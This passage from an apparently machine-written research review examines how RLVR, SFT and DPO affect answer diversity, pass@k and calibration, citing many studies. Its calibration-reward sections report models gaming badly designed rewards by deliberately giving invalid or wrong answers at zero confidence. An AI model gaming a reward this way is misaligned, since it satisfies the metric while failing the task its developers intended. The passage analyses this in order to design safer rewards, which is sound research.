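On AlpacaEval, SFT removed 32% of the base model's score, DPO 9% and RLVR 1%. RLVR changed the score little on both sets, and Khoriaty and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory. As with Tulu 3 on trivia, any effect of RLVR on these general prompts is a side effect.

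Part of the large drop at SFT may come from the chat template, which was used to prompt the later checkpoints, while the base model received plain text. The researchers also cut responses to at most 100 tokens, so the scores mostly describe how responses begin. The printed significance value of 1.0 for the drop from SFT to DPO on AlpacaEval is probably a misprint, since the researchers call the drop significant in the text and its size supports that.

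*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found almost no narrowing in Tulu 3 8B. Liu sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1.0 to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. All ten answers fell into one group for none of the questions with the base model, none after SFT, and one (0.5%) with the final model. The average number of groups per question was 9.46 for the base model, 9.02 after SFT and 9.31 for the final model.

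Liu did not test Tulu 3's DPO checkpoint separately. The change from 9.02 to 9.31 therefore reflects both DPO and RLVR, and one stage could have reduced variety while the other restored it.

The letter-pair method also misses much of the narrowing in meaning. It counted more than nine groups among ten answers from every Tulu 3 checkpoint, so it treats most rewordings as different answers. When Liu tested the assistant version of Qwen3-14B on all 790 TruthfulQA questions, grouping by letter pairs put all ten answers in one group for 40% of questions, and grouping by embeddings did so for 79%. Tulu 3's answers may have converged in meaning without this method detecting it.

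The loss of variety differed greatly among the models Liu tested. For Qwen3-14B's assistant version, the answers all fell into one group on 28.5% of the same 200 questions, compared with 1.0% for its base model. For Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B, the share was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, but the average number of groups fell by about 0.6 during both SFT and DPO. Zephyr had no RLVR stage, so a model can lose variety in this way without RLVR.

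### Maths answers converge under RLVR

Experiments that apply only RLVR to a base model give more direct evidence. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, studied two small Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR on the MATH training problems. They sampled 256 responses per problem and computed the entropy of the final answers. This entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on problems that the base model almost never solved.

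A loss of variety is easiest to identify on the hardest problems. On an easy problem, answer entropy can fall because the model stops making mistakes. But if nearly all of a model's answers to a problem are wrong both before and after training, a fall in entropy means that its wrong answers have become less varied. Kim and colleagues found that this often happened.

One suggested explanation is that training on the easier problems in a batch also makes the model more decisive on the hard ones. A hard problem whose sampled answers are all wrong does not affect a GRPO update, but the easier problems change the weights that the model uses for every problem. As the model becomes more decisive on the easier problems, it also becomes more decisive on the hard problem, where its most likely answer is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the entropy measurements do not test it directly.

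Majority voting helped less after RLVR, which also shows that the answers converged. A vote takes the most common answer among the samples, so it usually helps most when correct answers repeat and wrong ones vary. On 500 test problems, voting over 256 samples raised the 1.5B base model's accuracy by 11.4 points, from 60.6% to 72.0%. After RLVR, voting raised it by 6.6 points, from 74.2% to 80.8%. For the 3B model, the gain fell from 21.6 points to 15.9. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because a more accurate model has fewer errors to correct.

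The reasoning text also becomes less varied. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B Base on maths with GRPO and with DAPO. They sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training prompts at successive checkpoints. Lexical, logical and semantic diversity all fell steadily under both algorithms, even though DAPO loosens the clipping limit to encourage exploration.

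They looked for three-word sequences that appeared in at least half of the responses to a prompt, to see which parts of the text became fixed. Some of these sequences restated the problem and others were stock phrases such as "To solve this problem", but the number that were equations or algebraic steps grew fastest, so the model was repeating more of the mathematics as well as the phrases around it. Responses to a prompt usually fell into two to four groups with similar steps, so the model still used more than one approach.

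Responses to training prompts narrowed more than responses to new ones. At step 50, the count of repeated mathematical sequences was 856 for training prompts and 840 for new prompts. By step 200, the counts were 4,673 and 3,476. All the responses fell into one or two groups of reasoning for 45% of training prompts and 22% of new ones. Zhang and colleagues used this difference to detect which problems a model had trained on. Their detector, which measures how close a prompt's most similar responses are to each other, had an average AUROC of 0.70 across eight models, compared with 0.60 for the best existing method.

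With an AUROC of 0.70, the detector's scores for the two kinds of prompt still overlap considerably. For the publicly released models, the new problems also came mostly from hard competitions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the detector's success. The training experiment still shows that outputs become less varied on new problems too, although less strongly.

### How token entropy can rise while answers converge

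Earlier experiments found that RLVR usually lowers token entropy. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, report that some RLVR models have higher average token entropy than the models they started from, while their final answers are less varied. This can happen because many uncertain tokens have no effect on the answer.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 100 tokens. Before training, its first token picks one of two methods with equal probability, and every later token is certain. One method gives the answer 12 and the other gives 15. The entropy of the first token is ln 2, or 0.69, so the average entropy per token is 0.007. The entropy of the answer is also 0.69.

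After training, the model always chooses the method that gives 12. At ten other points, it is now equally likely to choose either of two equivalent words, such as "so" and "therefore". The token entropies add up to 6.9 and average 0.069, ten times as much as before. But answer entropy is zero, because every attempt ends in 12.

In general, the entropy of the whole response splits into two parts:

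H(response) = H(answer) + H(response given the answer)

The left side equals the sum of the token entropies, averaged over the model's own samples. Training can lower the first term on the right and raise the second by more, as in the example. Semantic diversity lies somewhere between the two entropies, because it responds to changes in method but much less to the choice between "so" and "therefore".

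The equation also shows that average token entropy is a poor measure of how varied the answers are. Jin and colleagues' model ended with a token entropy of only 0.018, but that adds up to 18 over a 1,000-token solution. Ten equally likely answers have an entropy of 2.3, so such a model could in principle give many different answers. Researchers have to sample the answers to find out whether they have converged.

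*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined which tokens RLVR affects. In written reasoning, most tokens are nearly certain because they complete a word, phrase or calculation already under way. A small share have high entropy, and many of these are "forking" tokens, where the reasoning can go in different directions. RLVR largely kept the base model's pattern of certain and uncertain tokens, and mainly adjusted the entropy of those that were already uncertain. Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as training on all tokens for an 8B model, and better for larger models.

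In the example above, the first token is a fork because it determines the answer, while the choice between "so" and "therefore" is uncertain but doesn't affect the answer. As a result, a change at a few forks can shift most attempts to one answer while barely affecting the average over all tokens.

### When every sample agrees

Agreement among a model's sampled answers can be used to measure uncertainty only if the answers vary when the model is uncertain. If training makes the model repeat its most likely answer whether it is right or wrong, agreement no longer helps identify wrong answers.

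Suppose a user samples ten answers to each of 100 questions, takes the most common answer, and checks it by hand whenever the samples disagree. Before training, the most common answer is wrong for 30 questions. The samples all agree on 3 of those, so the user checks the other 27. After training, the most common answer is wrong for only 20 questions, but the samples all agree on 10 of them. The number of unchecked errors therefore rises from 3 to 10, even though the model makes fewer errors overall.

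For questions on which all samples agree, agreement has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because right and wrong answers have the same score. Such questions made up 40% of the total in Liu's test of Qwen3-14B's assistant version on TruthfulQA, even by the strict letter-pair method. Over all 790 questions, the entropy of the answer groups had an AUROC of 0.548, barely better than chance.

Raising the temperature helped only a little. In a smaller test with 50 questions and five samples each, the share of questions on which the samples all agreed fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. Taking more samples didn't solve the problem either. The share was 46% with three samples and still 40% with ten.

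When all the answers to a question fell into a single group, agreement gave no information about whether they were correct, but token entropy still predicted correctness weakly, with an AUROC of 0.603. Token entropy also needs only one response. All these scores may be somewhat too low, because a small language model graded the answers and its grades matched the benchmark's reference answers only moderately well.

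On GSM8K, token entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.724. Keeping only the lowest-entropy half of the answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. But keeping the shortest half instead raised it to 96.0%, so token entropy may have worked largely because harder problems produce longer and less certain solutions.

Qwen3-14B's assistant version went through several kinds of post-training, so Liu's results do not show how much RLVR contributed. The link to RLVR comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that answer entropy falls even on problems the model almost never solves. On those problems, the model's answers agree more often, but mostly on a wrong answer.

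A comparison by Karouzos and colleagues suggests that equally accurate models can differ in how often they repeat the same mistake. On MATH algebra problems, the RL-Zero maths model and the Think model without its reasoning both solved about 49% on the first attempt. A majority vote over 16 samples added 15 points for RL-Zero but only 7 for Think. RL-Zero may have gained more because its wrong answers were more scattered, while Think more often repeated the same mistake. Karouzos and colleagues instead credit the greater variety among RL-Zero's correct solutions, but this is less likely because a vote counts only final answers, and correct final answers are all the same. A user could therefore catch more errors from RL-Zero than from Think by checking whether the samples agree.

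## Does RLVR lose problems the base model could solve?

Models trained with RLVR beat their base models on nearly every maths and coding test when each model gets one attempt per problem. If each gets a hundred attempts or more, the base model often catches up and sometimes solves more problems. The size of this effect depends on the test, the number of attempts and the length of training. The trained model may still be able to solve a problem it missed if it gets more attempts.

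### What pass@k can reveal

Average accuracy gives little weight to problems a model rarely solves, so researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a trained model always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest. Its base model has a 0.1 chance per attempt of solving each of 90% of the problems, and never solves the other 10%. With one attempt, the trained model scores 0.60 and the base model 0.09. The base model's score passes 0.60 at 11 attempts and reaches 0.90 at 64, while the trained model's score stays at 0.60.

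The softmax gives every token some probability, so no answer is impossible, and "cannot solve" has to mean that the success rate is below some threshold. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 256 attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1.2%. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

### Where the curves cross

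In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6. For maths, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. They also tested two models on code and one on maths problems with images. Those three models had already been through other post-training, so their pre-RLVR versions were not true base models.

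The trained models solved more problems at small k (few attempts per problem), but the base models usually overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two RLVR models known for strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead there, but their base models still overtook them as k increased.

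The problems solved before and after RLVR overlap heavily. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23. In a batch of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

Lower entropy could explain the gap, so Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, another American competition, this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so a user can't recover the lost problems just by raising the temperature. Lost variety could still be the cause, because a higher temperature also adds randomness to wording and arithmetic, and two models with equal token entropy can differ in how varied their answers are.

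### How the result changes during training

In a controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and 500 MATH problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
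| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

At step 450, the model solved about 43 fewer Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. On MATH, it solved five more problems than the base model at step 150 and four fewer at step 450, which are small differences for a single run. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss in pass@256.

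After a short training run, all six algorithms compared slightly beat the base model on MATH at k = 256, and three did so on Omni-MATH. These results don't fully support the main claim that base models consistently win at large k.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes losses late in training to overtraining. If a model solves a problem on half its attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still sharpen the model and reduce its success on other problems. On this view, RLVR lets the model solve new problems, but overtraining then masks the gain. The MATH results above fit this explanation, but the Omni-MATH results don't, because pass@256 was below its starting value at every checkpoint.

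A similar reversal appears in Tulu 3.1 8B, which was trained with an open recipe. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tested it on AMC 2023 with 512 samples per problem. After 2,400 RLVR steps, the model scored higher than its DPO starting point at pass@16 but lower at pass@256. An intermediate RLVR checkpoint also scored higher at pass@256 than the final one. The test has only 40 problems, so a few of them can determine which checkpoint scores higher.

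Li and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the models' internal representations. They took the last-token vector from each of many texts, measured how the variance of these vectors was spread across directions, and calculated the exponential of that spread's entropy, much as the Vendi score does for outputs. Effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. They suggest that a higher rank helps a model search for solutions, but call their findings mainly correlational. The rise during Tulu 3.1's SFT stage is not good evidence of more varied answers, because effective rank measures variation across different inputs rather than across repeated answers to one prompt, and SFT reduced output variety in Olmo 3 and OLMo 2.

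### How training on one problem affects another

Kim and colleagues argue that RLVR improves accuracy on easier problems while reducing it on the hardest ones. They grouped 500 MATH problems into bands by how often their 1.5B base model had solved them in 256 attempts. Of the 78 problems it had solved 65 to 128 times, 83% moved into a higher band after RLVR. Of the problems it had solved one to four times, 17% dropped to zero correct attempts, 61% stayed in the same band and the rest moved higher.

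The drop to zero is weak evidence of damage, because chance alone would produce much of it. Even without further training, a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of no successes in a fresh set of 256 attempts. Averaged over problems with one, two, three and four expected successes, the chance is 14%, close to the 17% observed. A second set of samples from the base model would have helped distinguish the effect of training from chance.

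Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) ran a stronger test in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They counted how many training questions a model had solved at least once by each point in an RLVR run, then drew the same number of samples from the same model without RLVR training. For both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR solved questions faster at first, but by the end it had solved fewer than repeated sampling from the original model.

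Song and colleagues found that the trained models produced fewer distinct answers than the untrained ones on unsolved questions as well as solved ones. Unsolved questions do not affect a GRPO update, so if the model treated every question independently, its answers to them would not change. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones through the shared weights.

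*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem about an idealised model. The model picks one of a fixed set of strategies, and training shifts probability towards those that succeed most often on average. Suppose strategy A solves 70% of problems, strategy B solves the other 30%, and training raises the model's probability of picking A from 60% to 99%.

| Attempts | Before training | After training |
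|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 69.6% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 72.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Raising A's probability lowers B's, so every gain in pass@1 reduces the chance of solving problems that only B can solve. Liu proves that the untrained model has the higher pass@k at every sufficiently large k if the hardest problems also depend only on strategies with below-average success. Its lead can become negligible, as the last row shows, because the trained model can still use B. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve pass@1 without this loss. The loss is also absent if each prompt has its own independent policy, which agrees with Song and colleagues' argument.

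Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, based on a theorem that assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates. This assumption rules out learning a new strategy or getting better at an old one. The theorem therefore explains how a model can lose the ability to solve some problems, but it doesn't show whether real models also learn something new.

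### A bonus for unfamiliar answers

To counter the narrowing, Song and colleagues reward answers that the model has rarely given. Maths questions suit this approach because the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over many samples. If the model has given an answer N times to a question, the bonus is

min(1, 1 ÷ √N)

This helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results, perhaps because it kept rewarding answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus raises an answer's reward while N is below 4 and lowers it once N is above 4. No bonus applies if every answer in a group is correct.

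A second method penalises repeated answers within the current group. In a group of eight, an answer that appears five times gets a penalty of 4/8, and one that appears once gets none. With this penalty, the Qwen model gave 5.39 distinct answers per eight samples on unsolved questions late in training, compared with 4.81 under ordinary GRPO. The number on solved questions stayed at about 2.28.

Both methods beat ordinary GRPO at almost every k from 1 to 32 on the combined maths tests, averaged over three random seeds. The repetition penalty kept more of the benefit at larger k by the end of training. Since the tests stopped at k = 32, they do not show whether either method does as well as the base model at 256 or 1,024 attempts.

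### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

A model can reach a correct final answer by chance, and this becomes more likely as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Some critics of pass@k therefore want to count a problem as solved only if the reasoning is also valid.

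Yue and colleagues manually checked solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, the base model had one for 5 of 6 (excluding one unclear case) and the RLVR model for 4 of 6. The samples are tiny, but lucky guesses do not seem to favour the base model much. The curves also crossed on coding problems, which is better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

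Guessing matters far more on multiple-choice questions. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the MATH training set. The table gives pass@k before and after training. ARC-c and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests.

| Test | k = 1 | k = 32 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 40.4 → 60.4 | 89.5 → 89.4 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
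| AIME 2024 | 13.6 → 22.6 | 49.7 → 57.3 | 66.7 → 73.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.4 → 9.2 | 28.1 → 29.9 | 46.7 → 46.7 |
| ARC-c | 35.4 → 62.3 | 96.9 → 96.3 | 100 → 100 |
| MMLU-Pro | 28.1 → 40.1 | 85.9 → 80.6 | 100 → 90.6 |

The largest loss is on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. Random guessing would score at least 96.6% with 32 attempts, higher than either model's score. The base model's perfect score at k = 256 therefore shows only that its answers were scattered enough to include every correct option. All the scores in that column for the two multiple-choice tests are multiples of 1/32, so each test probably used 32 questions, and GRPO's loss on MMLU-Pro would be three questions.

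On the competitions, where guessing is harder, the GRPO model matched or beat the base model at k = 256. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' AIME result for another RLVR model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They sampled up to 1,024 times, so the base model may overtake the RLVR model only beyond 256 attempts. Differences between the two training runs may also explain the conflict.

### Does longer training recover the losses?

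NVIDIA researchers argue in a 2025 paper on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) that earlier studies stopped training too soon. According to Yao and colleagues, the ProRL paper attributes the apparent limits of RLVR to runs of only a few hundred steps and reports that models find new kinds of solutions when trained for longer.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe the NVIDIA approach in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a very small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) and sampled at a temperature of 1.2 to keep the answers varied. When progress stalled or test scores fell, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. Without a reset, the penalty grows as the model moves away from its old reference and eventually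 holds back useful changes. In one case, extending a run without a reset made coding scores drop sharply, and a reset restored progress.

*Scaling Up RL* reports that average scores rose by 14.7 points in maths, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the answer format, since the starting model had put its answers in boxes instead of the requested tags. On several harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. The results show that long training can keep improving accuracy, but the paper doesn't report pass@k at large k, so they don't show whether such training preserves or extends the range of problems the model can solve.

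Longer training without these controls lowered pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' experiment. They also tested a KL penalty alone, with β = 0.001 and a fixed reference, and got similar pass@1 but much lower pass@128 than without the penalty. Their coefficient was ten times NVIDIA's and they did not use resets, so this result is compatible with NVIDIA's.

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by proposing that the range of solvable problems first shrinks and later expands. In their toy model, a familiar answer earns a moderate reward, a rare answer earns a higher one, and a third answer is wrong. At first the model seldom samples the rare answer, so training mostly moves probability from the wrong answer to the familiar one. Suppose the familiar answer earns 0.5 and the rare one 1. Once the wrong answer has almost disappeared, the average reward is slightly above 0.5. The familiar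 answer now has a small negative advantage and the rare one an advantage of nearly 0.5, so probability starts to move to the rare answer.

The second stage requires the rare answer to receive a higher reward than the familiar one. In RLVR, two correct answers both receive a reward of 1, so once the wrong answers are gone, their advantages are zero and neither becomes more likely relative to the other. Yao and colleagues reply that the probability ratio in the PPO-style objective creates differences between correct answers, but this doesn't explain why the rarer one would benefit.

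The account works better if the familiar answer is wrong and only the rare one is correct. Suppose the rare answer has a probability of 0.1% and the model makes eight attempts each time it sees the problem. The chance of at least one success is 11% over 15 visits and 98% over 500. Long training can therefore find rare solutions unless training on other problems makes them even rarer first, which Song and colleagues' results suggest often happens.

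The experiments only partly support the second stage. Entropy fell and did not recover under ordinary GRPO. It fell and then rose under GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole responses, and under modified versions of both algorithms that learn only from below-average answers. The modified GRPO solved 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 46.7% for the base model, a difference of six problems.

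### New problems from old skills

RLVR can also make new problems solvable in a practical number of attempts by making a model more reliable at steps it already knows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves performance on sub-tasks the model can already solve, which makes longer chains of reasoning possible. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is less than 1%. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the long problem on 36% of single attempts.

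Kim and colleagues found other evidence that RLVR does more than make existing correct answers more frequent. When they fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on its own correct solutions, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on the RLVR model's correct solutions raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to the RLVR model's 74.8%. They conclude that RLVR produced better solutions that the base model could not generate. The experiment shows that the RLVR model's solutions were more useful for training, but the base model might still produce similar ones very rarely.

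Neither mechanism helps if a model never succeeds at a problem and has no easier problems from which to learn the necessary steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument against standard RLVR and proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. Another option is to imitate a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. But when Kim and colleagues used a teacher's solutions only for problems that the base model could already solve, the model improved on the easier problems and got worse on the hardest, much as with RLVR.

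### Which tasks and budgets favour each model?

With up to about ten attempts per problem, the RLVR model does better than the base model on nearly all of these maths and coding tests. The evidence that RLVR loses problems is strongest beyond 100 attempts, on hard maths and code, after hundreds of steps of training on a narrow set of problems. It is weak for multiple-choice tests and for the easier MATH problems, where both models eventually solve almost everything. The evidence that RLVR lets a model solve new problems is strongest where training makes familiar steps reliable enough to combine. It is still unclear whether long training on many subjects also preserves rare solutions, because no one has published large-k results for such a model alongside those of its starting model.

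The base model's advantage when both models get many attempts at each problem is useful only to someone who can recognise a correct attempt, for example by running tests or a proof checker.

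## Can the training be changed to keep calibration and diversity?

Small experiments suggest that training can be changed to preserve calibration. When the reward also scores the model's stated confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) falls sharply, and accuracy often drops by no more than a point or two. If the score is badly designed, however, a model may get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Methods for keeping outputs varied have had more mixed results. Most of these tests used Qwen models and changed a single stage of training, so it is unclear how well the methods would work in a full training pipeline.

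### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

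If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. The average reward is therefore highest, at p², when the model states its true chance of being right. With p = 0.6, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, and claiming certainty gives 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Under plain RLVR, both would give 0.6.

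Because p² grows with p, the model also earns the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this, so the best policy under RLCR is calibrated without losing accuracy.

The experiment compared RLCR with plain RLVR and with a separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the RLVR model's response and predicts whether it is correct. All three models started from Qwen2.5-7B and were trained on HotpotQA.

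| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A second classifier, trained with squared error, had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.33 on the other datasets. RLCR's lead over the better classifier is small for ECE and larger for AUROC on unfamiliar tasks. In the maths experiment, RLCR and the classifiers all had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifiers ranked answers better (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR's clearest advantage is that the user runs one model instead of two.

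RLCR makes responses longer, averaging 249 tokens per HotpotQA question compared with 92 for plain RLVR. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, it wrote 113 tokens and its ECE was only 0.09. Asking the plain RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement comes from the reward.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high. When the model gave different answers to the same question on these datasets, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right.

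In another maths run, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. ECE on maths fell from 0.10 to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

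### When a wrong answer pays

The logarithmic score used in the experiments on predicting uncertain outcomes is also a proper scoring rule, but it can fail when combined with a reward for correctness. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). The table shows the average reward for a model that states its true chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Squared error (RLCR) | Logarithm |
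|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic reward, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, which is better on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues showed this with a game in which the model saw up to five random draws and predicted the next one. The model nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. Under RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, accuracy did not collapse under the logarithmic reward and was 59.5%.

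Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe from this kind of gaming. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe if

f′(q) ÷ (1 − q) = −g′(q) ÷ q > 0 for every q, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

Under the first condition, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the true chance of being correct. If both ratios equal w, the average reward changes with q at the rate p f′(q) + (1 − p) g′(q) = w(p − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it. The second condition ensures that a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one given with the same confidence.

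RLCR only just meets the second condition, since f(0) and g(0) are both 0. Doubling the weight on the squared error lowers f(0) to −1. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence then earns a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. If a logarithmic score replaces the squared error, f(q) falls without limit as q approaches zero.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz in which a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t ÷ (1 − t). Answering therefore has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. If t varies at random and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above t, the average score has the safe form. RLCR is the case in which t has density 2(1 − t), so low values are more common.

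Models did game the reward on ordinary datasets. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepMath, a set of hard maths problems. Accuracy was 39% to 53%, depending on difficulty, with a reward for correctness alone, but almost zero with either the logarithmic reward or the double-weight squared error. On the modified HotpotQA, the double-weight reward lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The model gave up mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong, as the theory predicts. RLCR's reward lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 points at any difficulty level on four datasets.

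The conditions describe the best possible policy, which training may not reach. A model trained with one reward that meets them, f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q), scored 33% on the easiest DeepMath problems, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded. A logarithmic reward with about a fifth of the usual weight caused no visible harm, although it breaks the conditions, but only for confidences below 1/203.

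### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration push an overconfident model's weights in opposite directions. They assume that the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Making right answers more common then raises average confidence, which was already too high. In their proof, the inner product of the two gradients equals

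−ℓ′ × Cov(correctness, confidence)

where ℓ′ is the rate at which the calibration loss grows with average confidence. Both factors are positive for such a model, so the product is negative and the gradients conflict.

The proof holds the accuracy target fixed, although training raises accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong. Its average confidence is 0.86, which is 0.26 too high. If training makes it right 61% of the time, its average confidence rises to 0.861, which is 0.261 above the old accuracy but only 0.251 above the new one. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, a shift from wrong answers to right ones cannot raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. The conflict therefore disappears if the target moves with accuracy and the calibration loss depends only on the gap between average confidence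 and that target.

Accuracy and calibration can still interfere during training because RLCR gives each response a single reward, which GRPO applies to every token. Suppose a group contains two correct answers at 90% confidence, one correct answer at 10% and one wrong answer at 10%. Their rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.19 and −0.01, with a mean of 0.54. The third answer is correct but earns less than the mean, so training makes its reasoning less likely.

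RLCR also weakens the incentive to solve hard problems. If the model's success rate on a problem is p, the best average reward under RLCR is p², which grows at a rate of 2p, while the RLVR reward grows at a rate of 1. An extra point of accuracy therefore raises the reward only a fifth as much as under RLVR when the success rate is 10%, but 1.8 times as much when it is 90%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation could offset some of this, but Damani and colleagues leave that step out.

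According to RLCR's theorem, the best final policy doesn't sacrifice accuracy. But interference affects the updates that lead to that policy, so a model can still lose accuracy during training, especially if training ends early.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

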